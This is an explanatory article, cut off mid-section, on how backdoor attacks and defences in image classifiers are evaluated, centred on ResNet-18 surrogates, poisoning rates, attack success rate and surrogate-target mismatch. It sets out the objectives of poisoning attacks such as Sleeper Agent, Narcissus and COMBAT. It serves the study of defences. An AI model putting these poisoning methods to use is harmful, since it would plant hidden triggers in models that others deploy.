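# ResNet-18 and other surrogate models in backdoor defence experiments

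## Backdoor attacks, surrogate models and the numbers a test reports

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally except when its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes the model give an output the attacker chose. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs that recognised ordinary stop signs but classified those with a special sticker as speed limit signs. Researchers study such attacks, and the defences against them, mostly through experiments in which they plant a backdoor in an image classifier, apply a defence, and measure how often the trigger still works. The classifier is often a surrogate, which stands in for a model that is unknown, unavailable or too resource-intensive to use. A common choice is ResNet-18, a fairly small image network from 2015.

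A typical experiment uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally into ten classes such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. Of the photographs, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. Acting as the attacker, the experimenter adds a trigger to 500 training images and changes their labels to, say, "aeroplane". The experimenter then trains a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 images, with nothing to mark the altered ones. The test measures how often the model classifies ordinary images correctly and how often it classifies triggered images from other classes as "aeroplane". *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports both rates for SSBA, an attack whose faint trigger differs from image to image. With 500 poisoned images, the ResNet-18 classified 91.20% of ordinary images correctly and assigned the attacker's label to 84.08% of the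 triggered ones.

### What the attacker changes

The 500 altered images are the poisoned samples, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate, here 500/50,000 or 1%. "Aeroplane" is the target class, the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. Because the attacker changed the labels, this is dirty-label poisoning. A frog image with the trigger is now labelled "aeroplane", and anyone who looks at it can see the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels correct, usually by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, here real aeroplanes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but rely on more realistic assumptions about what an attacker can do.

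Papers differ in the denominator they use for the poisoning rate. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines the rate as the number of altered samples divided by the size of the whole training set, which is the definition to assume unless a paper states another. A clean-label attacker who works only within the target class has 5,000 images to choose from on CIFAR-10, so the rate under this definition cannot exceed 10%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) instead measures clean-label poisoning as a share of the target class. A rate of 0.5 under that definition would be 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, or 5% of the training set. The two definitions differ by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and by a factor of 100 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 equal classes. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on a clean-label attack, reports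 both rates.

Some attacks also alter images that the poisoning rate doesn't count. WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, has a training mode that adds triggers to extra images but keeps their true labels. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* does this to 20% of the training set, so at a nominal poisoning rate of 50%, only 30% of the images are untouched. A fall in ordinary accuracy at such a rate may be due more to the shortage of normal training data than to the defence.

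### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger:

clean accuracy = (clean test images classified correctly) / (all clean test images)

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the target class:

ASR = (triggered images from other classes assigned to the target class) / (all triggered images from other classes)

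The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are aeroplanes. If aeroplane is the target class, the experimenter sets those aside and puts the trigger on the other 9,000. If the model then classifies 7,650 of them as aeroplanes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 7,650/9,000, or 85%.

Excluding the aeroplanes matters most when the model has no backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the ASR as a probability over the whole test distribution, with no such exclusion. Taken literally, this formula would add the 1,000 aeroplanes to both halves of the fraction. If the backdoored model still recognised all of them, the result would be 8,650/10,000, or 86.5%, which is a small difference. But a good model with no backdoor labels nearly all aeroplanes, and very few other images, as aeroplanes. The literal formula would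 give it an ASR of around 10%, when the true figure is close to zero. A defence that had completely removed a backdoor would therefore appear to have left the attack working about 10% of the time.

ASR also doesn't show how the model classifies the triggered images that escape the attacker's class. In the example there are 1,350 of them, which the model may have classified correctly or assigned to another wrong class. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore add robust accuracy in *BackdoorBench*, a broad benchmark of attacks and defences. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their original class. If it classifies 1,100 of the 1,350 correctly, robust accuracy is 12.2%, and the remaining 2.8% of the triggered images are assigned to wrong classes other than the attacker's. Wu, Chen and colleagues state that ASR and robust accuracy can add up to at most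 100%. This holds only if images from the target class are left out, since a triggered aeroplane that the model classifies as an aeroplane would otherwise count towards both.

Clean accuracy needs to be compared with the accuracy of the same network trained the same way on unpoisoned data. The attacker wants little or no gap between the two. In Gu and colleagues' definition of the attack, the user checks the model on held-out images and rejects it if accuracy falls below a threshold, so a model whose backdoor lowers accuracy too far is rejected before anyone uses the trigger.

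Both numbers change when the experimenter repeats the training. With 9,000 triggered images, the sampling error on an ASR of 85% is about 0.4 percentage points, but a new random start or a new random choice of images to poison can shift the result by much more. Wu and colleagues report large fluctuations of this kind. For SSBA under one of the defences in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, the mean ASR over 50 random seeds was 18.74%, with a standard deviation of 4.20 points. A single training run is therefore weak evidence for a difference of a few points in ASR, however many test images are used.

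### Surrogate model and target model

In the original scenario of *BadNets*, a user outsources training to another party, who returns a model with a backdoor. That attacker knows exactly which network will be trained because the user specified it. If an attacker can only add images to a dataset, someone else will choose and train the network, perhaps much later. An attacker who needs a model to design the poisoned samples then has to use a substitute. NIST describes the same procedure for availability poisoning, a related attack that aims to degrade a model's performance on all inputs. The most popular method for such attacks, when the attacker has only partial knowledge of the system, is to generate the poisoned samples for a surrogate model and transfer them to the target model.

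The target model, which many papers call the victim model, is the model whose behaviour the experiment is meant to establish. It is unrelated to the target class, which is a label, although papers often use both terms in the same paragraph. In the default set-up of *Checkerboard*, the target model is a ResNet-18 and the target class is class 0, which is aeroplanes in CIFAR-10.

A surrogate is matched if it has the same architecture as the target model, and mismatched otherwise. A network's architecture is the kinds, number and size of its layers and the connections between them. Two networks with the same architecture can have quite different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a matched surrogate is not a copy of the target. Transfer is the extent to which a result obtained with the surrogate holds on the target. The term applies whether the surrogate was used to craft the poisoned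 data, to filter it, or to represent the models that people deploy.

### ResNet-18 and its relatives

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family because adding layers to an image network beyond a certain depth made it less accurate, even on the images it had trained on. ResNets use skip connections, which add the input of a small group of layers to the group's output. If the input is x and the layers compute F(x), the group passes on F(x) + x. The layers then only have to learn a correction to x, and a group with nothing useful to add can leave x nearly unchanged. Skip connections improved accuracy mainly in deeper networks. At 18 layers, the versions with and without them were about equally accurate on ImageNet, a large image collection, though the version with them learned faster.

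ResNet-18 is named for its 18 layers with weights. The first is a convolution, a layer that slides small filters across the image. Sixteen more convolutions follow in four stages, each made of two blocks of two layers. Each layer has 64 filters in the first stage, 128 in the second, 256 in the third and 512 in the fourth. A fully connected layer then turns the result into one score per class. The network has about 11 million parameters, or adjustable numbers.

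Kaiming He and colleagues designed ResNet-18 for ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The first convolution halves the width and height, and a pooling layer halves them again. This would reduce a CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 before the first block, and to a single point by the last stage. Experimenters therefore usually change these first layers. *First-Passage Approach to Optimizing Perturbations for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the common modification, which uses 3-by-3-pixel filters instead of 7-by-7, moves them one pixel at a time instead of two, and removes the pooling layer. The last stage then has a 4-by-4 grid. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) explains that the original layers discard too much of a small image, which seriously degrades performance.

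Papers often call the adapted version "ResNet-18" without noting the change. It is easy to confuse with the much thinner networks that He and colleagues built for CIFAR-10. Their ResNet-20 has two more layers than ResNet-18 but only 0.27 million parameters, about a fortieth as many.

Another variant, PreAct-ResNet-18, has the same components as the original in a different order. In the original block, each convolution is followed by batch normalisation (which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard range) and then ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), with the last ReLU applied after the skip connection is added. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved normalisation and ReLU in front of the convolutions so that the signal on the skip path passes through unchanged. *BackdoorBench* uses the PreAct variant. On CIFAR-10, *Improving the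 Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses the original for some attacks and PreAct for others. Strictly speaking, each is a mismatched surrogate for the other, though a very close one.

VGG, MobileNet, DenseNet and the vision transformer also recur in this literature. VGG is an older design, a plain stack of mostly 3-by-3 convolutions without skip connections. MobileNet is a family of small convolutional networks for phones and similar devices, which save computation by splitting each convolution into two steps. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, joined side by side rather than added together as in a ResNet. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other through attention, which language models also use. The common ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16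 by 16 pixels.

### Where defences act

Defences fall into three groups according to when they act. Before training, the defender inspects the dataset and tries to remove the poisoned samples. During training, the defender controls the learning procedure and changes it so that the model does not learn the backdoor, often by alternating between identifying suspicious samples and training on the rest. After training, the defender tries to detect a backdoor in the finished model or remove it, for instance by deleting the neurons that seem responsible or by training a little further on clean images. Of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% propose defences that act after training and 33% propose defences that act during it. Wu and colleagues list a separate stage for defences that screen inputs while the model is in use, which also do not change the training.

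Whatever the stage, the experimenter judges a defence by the ASR and clean accuracy that remain once it has done its work. How well it appears to hold on those numbers, in that experiment, is its measured robustness. *BackdoorBench* also combines the two into one score, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

In this score, a rise in attack success rate (ASR) or clean accuracy counts as a fall of zero. A defence that lowers ASR from 85% to 5% and clean accuracy by two points scores (0.80 − 0.02 + 1)/2, or 0.89. A defence that changes neither scores 0.5, so 0.55 or 0.6 is only slightly better than having no effect. The score also depends on the attack used. A defence can score well against standard attacks without having been tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

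## What the ResNet-18 stands for, and why it is so often chosen

A ResNet-18 can have three roles in a backdoor experiment. An attacker may use it to design poisoned samples for a network that someone else will train later. A defender may use it to inspect a dataset or to imitate a model. Or the experimenter may train it as the only target model, in place of the larger networks that people deploy. An ASR of 5% after a defence supports a different claim in each role, and different evidence would refute each claim.

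### The attacker's surrogate

The attacker's surrogate stands in for a target model that doesn't exist yet. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) uses one to design the trigger for its clean-label attack. An experiment that uses only BadNets has no attacker's surrogate, because the BadNets trigger is a fixed patch that the attacker can choose without a model.

A surrogate can differ from its target in training data as well as architecture. In Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, both models were ResNet-18s, but the attacker trained the surrogate first on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 other classes, and then only on CIFAR-10 images of the target class. It still counts as a matched surrogate.

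A high ASR obtained with a matched surrogate supports the claim that the attack works when the attacker knows or correctly guesses the architecture. The wider claim that it works on an unknown network would fail if the same poisoned samples gave a low ASR on a target with another architecture. The experimenter should first check that this target can learn a backdoor from a simple attack such as BadNets, because otherwise the low ASR might be due to how it was trained.

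*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) tests part of the wider claim. In its main experiments, the surrogate and the target have identical training configurations. The paper then keeps the target fixed and varies the surrogate across ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, and across two optimisers (algorithms that adjust the weights). This tests how much a wrong guess about the target's configuration weakens the attack, but not how the attack performs on other targets.

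### The defender's surrogate

In *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the defender screens a dataset by training a classifier on it and extracting the classifier's internal representation of each image. The method reconstructs each representation as closely as possible from those of trusted images of the same class, 30 per class by default. It then flags images whose reconstruction errors point in a shared direction. The default classifier is a ResNet-18, but Yang and colleagues note that the defender controls the training and may choose any architecture.

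This ResNet-18 is used to find poisoned samples, so it doesn't have to resemble any deployed model. The direct claim is that it finds them at a certain rate, and an attack whose samples it misses would refute that. People usually also want to conclude that the filtered dataset is safe to train on, but a high detection rate doesn't establish this. With BadNets at a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the method found 98.20% of the 500 poisoned images and missed about nine. Zeng and colleagues obtained an ASR of 88.12% from only 25 dirty-label BadNets images, so the effect of the remaining nine needs testing. If another network learned the trigger from those nine images, the dataset would be unsafe for that network.

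A defender who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs may train a surrogate to copy it. The surrogate could match the original on all ordinary images and still lack its backdoor, so agreement on those images is weak evidence that the backdoor was copied. Finding no backdoor in the surrogate suggests that the original has none only if copying transfers backdoors, which the experimenter can check by copying models with known backdoors.

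### The experimenter's stand-in

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that repairs a finished model. The defender has the model's parameters and a clean reference set equal to 5% of the training data, so doesn't need a surrogate, but the experimenters need one because they can't test every model that someone might want to repair. They mainly use ResNet-18 on all three datasets (CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and the traffic-sign collection GTSRB). On CIFAR-10, the defence lowers the average attack success rate across six attacks from 99.71% to 2.43%, and average clean accuracy from 93.73% to 92.24%.

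These numbers are good evidence that the defence works on ResNet-18s trained in this way. Extending the claim to image classifiers in general means generalising from one example. If the defence left a high ASR or ruined clean accuracy on even one other architecture, that would refute the general claim but not the claim about ResNet-18.

Iwahana and colleagues also test a second network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. There their method beats all eight rival defences on both ASR and clean accuracy, including FT-SAM, which had led it by less than one percentage point on each measure on ResNet-18. The order of two defences can therefore change even between networks of the same family, although repeating the training on ResNet-18 might also have reversed such a small lead.

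### Two roles in one paper

Yang and colleagues use one ResNet-18 to inspect the data, then delete the flagged images and train a new ResNet-18 from scratch on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the retrained models have a mean attack success rate of 0.54%. When they instead delete the same number of images from each class at random, the mean rate is 93.56%. This control rules out the possibility that a smaller training set alone weakened the backdoor.

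The first ResNet-18 is the defender's tool, and the second represents whatever model a user might train on the cleaned data. Because both have the same architecture, the experiment can't show whether a different network would learn the trigger from the samples that the first ResNet-18 missed. A ResNet-18 may learn little about the trigger from samples that another ResNet-18 misses, in which case retraining one would be an unusually easy test.

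Yang and colleagues repeat the inspection with three other networks and find that detection remains high. They describe this as varying the "victim model architecture", although in their threat model the defender picks that network. They retrain only ResNet-18, so a reader who took the phrase literally might think they had tested the cleaned data on four target architectures rather than one.

A default network can also affect which attacks a defence is tested against. The main comparison in *SCR* concentrates on attacks with an ASR above 80% before any defence. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, three clean-label attacks fell short of this in every configuration tried, so the experimenters left them out. Some such threshold is reasonable, since a defence can't be shown to remove a backdoor that never formed. But an attack that fails on one network may succeed on another, so experimenters should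 recheck the list of attacks whenever the target changes. It helps to record each model's role as well as its name, for example "inspector: ResNet-18; retrained target: ResNet-18; attacker's surrogate: none".

### Cost

The simplest reason to use ResNet-18 is that it takes little compute to train. Abad and colleagues surveyed defence papers and found a general preference for simpler models, which may need less time and fewer resources. The compute added up quickly in their own experiments, which combined 15 defences with five attacks, several poisoning rates, three datasets and four architectures. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of compute, or about an hour and a half each.

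The study's total compute use was higher. The reported experiments used about 78% of the available computing credits, and with preparation and repeats the study used up the annual allocation of two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. Many runs on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after needing over 300 GB of memory. If the four architectures had used equal amounts of compute, each would account for about 43 of the 170 days, so a benchmark of this size could save around four months of compute by testing only one.

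The saving is much smaller for a paper that proposes a single defence. According to Abad and colleagues, such papers typically compare their own defence with five or six others and use between one and five attacks. Testing seven defences against five attacks takes 35 runs. At an hour and a half each, adding a second architecture on one dataset would take about two days, or about three weeks with ten repeats. This estimate is rough because the average run time mixes small datasets with ImageNet-1K. Still, computing time seems a fairly weak reason for not testing a second architecture, even if it seems a good reason for not testing ten.

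### Comparability with earlier results

A new defence is easier to judge against older ones when all are tested with the same model and dataset, most commonly a ResNet and CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the wide use of CIFAR-10 makes studies easier to compare.

The benefit is smaller than it looks, because experiments with the same network, dataset and attack can still differ a lot. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Iwahana and colleagues poison 10% of the training data, train for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and report an ASR of 100% without a defence. Zeng and colleagues poison 0.05%, train for 200 epochs and report 88.12%. Yang and colleagues poison 1%. The networks may differ too, since the name "ResNet-18" covers several variants. It is therefore risky to copy a number from one paper's table into another's, even when the headings match.

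Rerunning the older defences in the new set-up is safer, and often feasible, since about 80% of the surveyed papers come with source code. The comparison may still be unfair on a new architecture, because a defence's published settings may suit the network it was developed on. Abad and colleagues kept the default settings for every defence, which they considered the only fair and realistic option, but they concede that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. Anyone who tunes a new defence for a second architecture should put the same effort into tuning the older ones.

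### A fixed architecture as an experimental control

Zeng and colleagues give a better argument for using a single network. They compare their attack with others that also need surrogates, and note that a mismatch between surrogate and target affects each attack differently. They therefore use ResNet-18 as the target in most experiments and as the surrogate for every attack that needs one.

Suppose attack A reaches an ASR of 90% with a matched surrogate and 40% with a mismatched one, while attack B reaches 80% and 75%. An experimenter who tests both with mismatched surrogates will find B far ahead and may conclude that B has the better trigger, when A is just more sensitive to the mismatch. Giving both attacks matched surrogates rules out mismatch as the cause of any gap between them.

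With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the Narcissus attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.36%, against 3.21% for Label-Consistent, an older clean-label attack. A mismatch in architecture can't explain the gap. The two attacks' surrogates were trained on different data, but this favoured Label-Consistent, whose surrogate was trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

With the architecture fixed, the experiment ranks attacks only for the case in which every attacker has the right architecture. If a mismatch affects some attacks more than others, the ranking may change when attackers have the wrong one. Zeng and colleagues recognise this and vary the surrogate in a separate experiment, in which their own attack still performs well. Fixing the architecture for the comparison and then varying it is sound practice. A paper that only fixes it provides a controlled comparison but no evidence about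 targets whose architecture is unknown.

### How much of the literature depends on ResNets

The survey by Abad and colleagues covers defence papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. ResNets are the most common models in these papers, followed by VGG networks, vision transformers, custom convolutional networks and DenseNets. The ResNet group includes ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 as well as wide and PreAct versions, so the share of papers that rely on ResNet-18 alone is unknown.

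Most of the papers test one to three types of model. A type is a whole family, so a paper with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, like that of Iwahana and colleagues, counts as having one. The choice of datasets is similarly narrow. CIFAR-10 is the most common, and only about 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K. According to the survey's introduction, over 73% of defences are tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The conclusion has a much stronger claim, that 73% are tested *only* on those two. The introduction's version is safer to cite, because the conclusion's is hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that most defences are tested on three datasets.

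Abad and colleagues worry that defences have become tuned to one architecture. A defence might exploit some property of residual blocks (the groups of layers that a skip connection bridges) and fail on networks without them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if researchers try out ideas on a ResNet and publish the ones that work, the published defences will tend to suit ResNets. The counts show that the conditions for such tuning exist, but only tests on other architectures can show whether it has happened. The survey's own tests give the worry some support, since detection defences did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. Abad and colleagues recommend choosing models from different families instead of just adding more models, which means that using ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 together is barely better than using one of them.

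ResNet-18 was still a common default in late 2025 and 2026. Besides the papers by Iwahana and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) uses it as the target model on standard backdoor datasets, with another ResNet-18, trained on different images, as the attacker's proxy, or surrogate. For datasets enlarged with computer-generated images, the paper uses ResNet-50 in both roles. *IU* (2026), which presents an attack with a nearly invisible trigger, uses ResNet-18 as its baseline and adds ResNet-50 and a vision transformer as further checks. Under the same settings, both clean accuracy and ASR were higher on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18. At least for this attack, testing a defence only on ResNet-18 would therefore mean testing it against the weaker backdoor.

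## How an attack comes to depend on the model it was crafted on

The ASR of an attack can differ between two target models for two reasons. One model may learn the trigger more readily than the other, which can happen with any attack. Or the attacker may have fitted the poisoned samples to a surrogate that resembles one target more than the other. The second reason applies only to attacks that use a surrogate, and its importance depends on how they use it. Some use the surrogate only to choose which images to poison, while others use it to alter those images or to design the trigger.

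### Attacks that use no surrogate

BadNets needs no surrogate model, and neither does Blended, another early attack, which mixes a faint, fixed pattern into the whole image. Their attack success rates therefore cannot depend on one.

BadNets and Blended were designed for dirty-label poisoning, and they do much worse when the labels stay correct. Zeng and colleagues found that, with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, BadNets fell from 88.12% to 2.60% and Blended from 77.99% to 1.40%. A network can classify a patched aeroplane correctly without learning anything about the patch. Most attacks that use a surrogate are clean-label attacks that try to get around this problem.

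*Checkerboard* gets around it without a surrogate. It assumes that a network will learn a pattern easily if the pattern stands out from the ordinary variation among photographs, and it measures this as

δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Here δ is the pattern, written as a list of changes to pixel values, and Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how their pixel values vary together. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a pattern scores highly if it makes neighbours differ. The attacker assumes a simple model in which each pixel is linked only to those directly beside, above and below it, rather than estimating Σ from data. Under that model, the best pattern is a checkerboard. The pixel in row u and column v changes by (−1)^(u+v) times a fixed strength, which is 10/255 of the full range on CIFAR-10.

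With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, this trigger reached an ASR of 95.72% on ResNet-18. Across targets, the ASR ranged from 98.83% on DenseNet-121 to 35.77% on a small vision transformer. The attack used no surrogate, so a mismatched surrogate can't explain this gap. *Checkerboard* suggests that transformers trained from scratch need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, and the transformers' clean accuracy was also lower. A fall in ASR on a new target therefore doesn't by itself show that an attack transfers badly from its surrogate. Running a surrogate-free attack on the same targets gives some idea of how much the ASR varies for other reasons.

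### Choosing which images to poison

Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, keep the trigger fixed and use a surrogate only to choose the images that receive it. They look for images that are hard to recognise as members of the target class, on the theory that a network will rely on the trigger when the rest of the image is of little help. In one version, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet turns each target-class image into a list of features. The score of an image x is

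s(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the k images most similar to x, with k = 50, and d is one minus the cosine similarity of the two feature lists. The images with the highest scores, which are the least typical of their class, receive the trigger. In another version, the attacker trains a ResNet-18 on the target class together with unrelated images, and picks the target-class images with the highest loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce).

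The surrogate can affect only how much the attack gains from using selected images instead of random ones. With the BadNets trigger on 250 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 target, the attack success rate (ASR) was 30.81% for random images and between 75.57% and 90.01% for selected ones, depending on the model that selected them. Selection therefore added about 45 percentage points with the least effective selecting model and about 14 more with the most effective.

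Selecting with a surrogate can also weaken an attack. On GTSRB, whose traffic signs look little like the images the surrogate learned from, one of the ResNet-18 selectors lowered the attack success rate of the Blended trigger on a VGG-19 target from 24.89% to 16.58%.

For some triggers, nearly all of the ASR depends on which images are poisoned. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, tested a faint trigger that slightly coarsens the blue values of an image. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its ASR was 1.37% when the images were chosen at random and 82.54% when they were chosen by how a network misclassified them in a preliminary training run. The selection rule counts how often the network got an image right and later got it wrong, and which wrong classes it chose. These counts depend on the whole course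 of training, so two surrogates with the same architecture may select different images.

### Perturbing the images

The Label-Consistent attack uses a surrogate to make small changes to target-class images so that they are harder to classify, then adds a fixed trigger. If the changes don't make the images harder for the target model, the attack is little more than clean-label BadNets. The difference in ASR between the two attacks therefore gives a rough idea of how much Label-Consistent depends on the surrogate. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports an ASR of 65.69% for Label-Consistent and 5.49% for clean-label BadNets with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, so a mismatch between surrogate and target could lower ASR by up to about 60 points at that poisoning rate. A mismatch could hardly have lowered the 3.21% that Label-Consistent reached with Zeng and colleagues' 25 images.

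*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) depends more heavily on the surrogate. Its poisoned images don't contain the trigger. Each has its own faint perturbation, which changes no pixel value by more than 16/255 of the full range in the main experiments. At test time the attacker adds the trigger, a visible patch, to images from one source class, such as dogs, aiming to make the model assign them to the target class, such as cats. Souri and colleagues calculate the ASR over the source class only, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for attacks on all the other classes.

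Their problem has two levels:

choose δ to minimise the average of L(F(x + p; θ(δ)), yₜ) over source-class images x,

where θ(δ) is the θ that minimises Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the training set.

F is the surrogate and θ is its weights. The training images are xᵢ, with labels yᵢ. The perturbation added to image i is δᵢ, which is zero for all but the M images the attacker poisons. The trigger patch is p, the target class is yₜ, and L is the loss.

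The upper line is the attacker's aim, which is to make the trained network assign source-class images with the patch to the target class. The lower line is ordinary training on the poisoned data. The attacker can't judge a set of perturbations without knowing which weights they produce in training, and finding the best set exactly would require differentiating through an entire training run, which is infeasible for a deep network.

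Souri and colleagues therefore replace the problem with one about gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, written ∇θ L, is a list with one number per weight that shows how the loss changes when that weight changes. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. The attack uses two such lists:

g_train = average of ∇θ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the M poisoned images

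g_adv = average of ∇θ L(F(x + p; θ), yₜ) over K source-class training images

It then adjusts the perturbations to minimise the alignment loss

A = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. When A is small, a training step that helps the network fit the poisoned images also moves it towards assigning images with the patch to the target class, even though the network never sees the patch in training.

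Every gradient in A comes from the surrogate F at particular weights θ. In a ResNet-18, each gradient has about 11 million entries, one for each weight. A VGG network has a different number of weights, with different functions, and A does not reward perturbations for aligning a VGG's gradients as well. Even a second ResNet-18 starts from different random weights and goes through different values of θ during training. Changing the surrogate can therefore change nearly the whole ASR, because the poisoned images contain no trigger that the target could learn directly.

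### A toy calculation

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the surrogate and the target each have only two weights, and that all gradients have a length of about 1. On the surrogate, the attacker has found perturbations for which g_train = (0.9, 0.44) and g_adv = (1, 0). Their dot product is

0.9 × 1 + 0.44 × 0 = 0.90

On the target model, the same images give g_train = (0.9, −0.44) and g_adv = (0.5, 0.87), so the dot product is

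0.9 × 0.5 − 0.44 × 0.87 ≈ 0.07

A small training step of size η along g_train lowers the attacker's loss by about η times the dot product. With η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.090 on the surrogate and 0.0067 on the target, so the drop is about 13 times larger on the surrogate. The alignment loss A is 0.10 on the surrogate and 0.93 on the target, but the attacker sees only the surrogate's value.

This doesn't mean that the ASR would be 13 times lower. Training takes thousands of steps, most of the images are clean, and the ASR counts final decisions rather than changes in loss. A weak effect in the right direction might still be enough for the attack to work, or the clean images might cancel it. In Souri and colleagues' experiments, perturbations made on one ResNet-18 gave an ASR of 85.27% on another ResNet-18 and around 30% on MobileNetV2 and VGG11.

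Some attacks fail even when the surrogate and the target model share an architecture. An older attack, Hidden Trigger, alters a target-class image until the surrogate's internal features for it resemble those of an image with the trigger. It depends on the target model keeping the weights of the surrogate's feature layers, as some users do when they adapt an existing network. When Souri and colleagues instead trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, Hidden Trigger had a success rate of 3.50%, compared with 78.84% for their own attack on the same pairs of classes.

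### Designing the trigger

Zeng and colleagues' Narcissus attack takes the trigger itself from the surrogate. Its objective has only one level:

δ* = the δ in Δ that minimises Σ L(f_sur(x + δ), t) over the images x in Dₜ

Here δ is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every poisoned image, whereas Sleeper Agent perturbs each image separately. Δ is the set of permitted patterns, Dₜ is the attacker's collection of images from the target class t, and f_sur is the surrogate. The sum is small when the surrogate assigns a very high probability to class t for the images with the pattern. These images already belong to t, so if t is "bird", the best pattern makes the surrogate even more confident that a picture of a bird shows a bird. The attacker adjusts the pixels of δ while the surrogate's weights stay fixed, and does not have to match weight gradients.

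Zeng and colleagues use decision boundaries, the surfaces that separate inputs assigned to different classes, to explain why the attack transfers between networks. A pattern designed to make a network classify frogs as birds has to push the frog images across a boundary, which may lie in a different place in another network. The Narcissus pattern instead points towards the inside of the bird class. According to Zeng and colleagues, that direction depends mainly on where the bird images cluster and less on where a particular network's boundary lies.

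The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 82.05% for all nine pairs of surrogate and target model tested. This fits the account above, but it would also fit a simpler one, in which the pattern is easy for any convolutional network to learn. If the surrogate represented the target class poorly, the ASR should fall under the first explanation but not the second.

In Narcissus, the surrogate determines the pattern in both the poisoned images and the test images, so in principle changing it can affect all of the ASR above what an arbitrary trigger achieves. But other settings can change the ASR just as much. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Zeng and colleagues report an ASR of 97.36% after making the trigger three times as strong at test time. Huynh and colleagues report 47.86% with the same number of images and the same limit on the perturbation, but without the strengthening and with another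 target class. *Checkerboard* reports 0.53% with 20 images, a tighter limit and no strengthening. In all three papers, the surrogate was a ResNet-18 or its PreAct variant and matched the target model. A low ASR for Narcissus may therefore be due to these other settings rather than the surrogate.

### Training the trigger and the surrogate together

Narcissus designs its trigger on a surrogate trained only on clean images. The target model will train on poisoned data, so its weights will differ from the surrogate's. Huynh and colleagues try to imitate this effect by training a generator and the surrogate classifier in turn. The generator produces a faint trigger suited to each image.

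In each round, the surrogate takes a training step on a mixture of clean images and target-class images with the current trigger, as the target model eventually will. The generator then takes a step to reduce

L(f(G(x)), c) + λ₂ ‖trigger‖² + λ_d L(h(G(x)), y)

where G(x) is the image with its trigger, f is the surrogate, c is the target class and y is the correct class. The first term rewards triggers that send any image to the target class, and the second keeps them faint. In the third, h is a separate classifier trained only on clean data, which should still recognise the image correctly.

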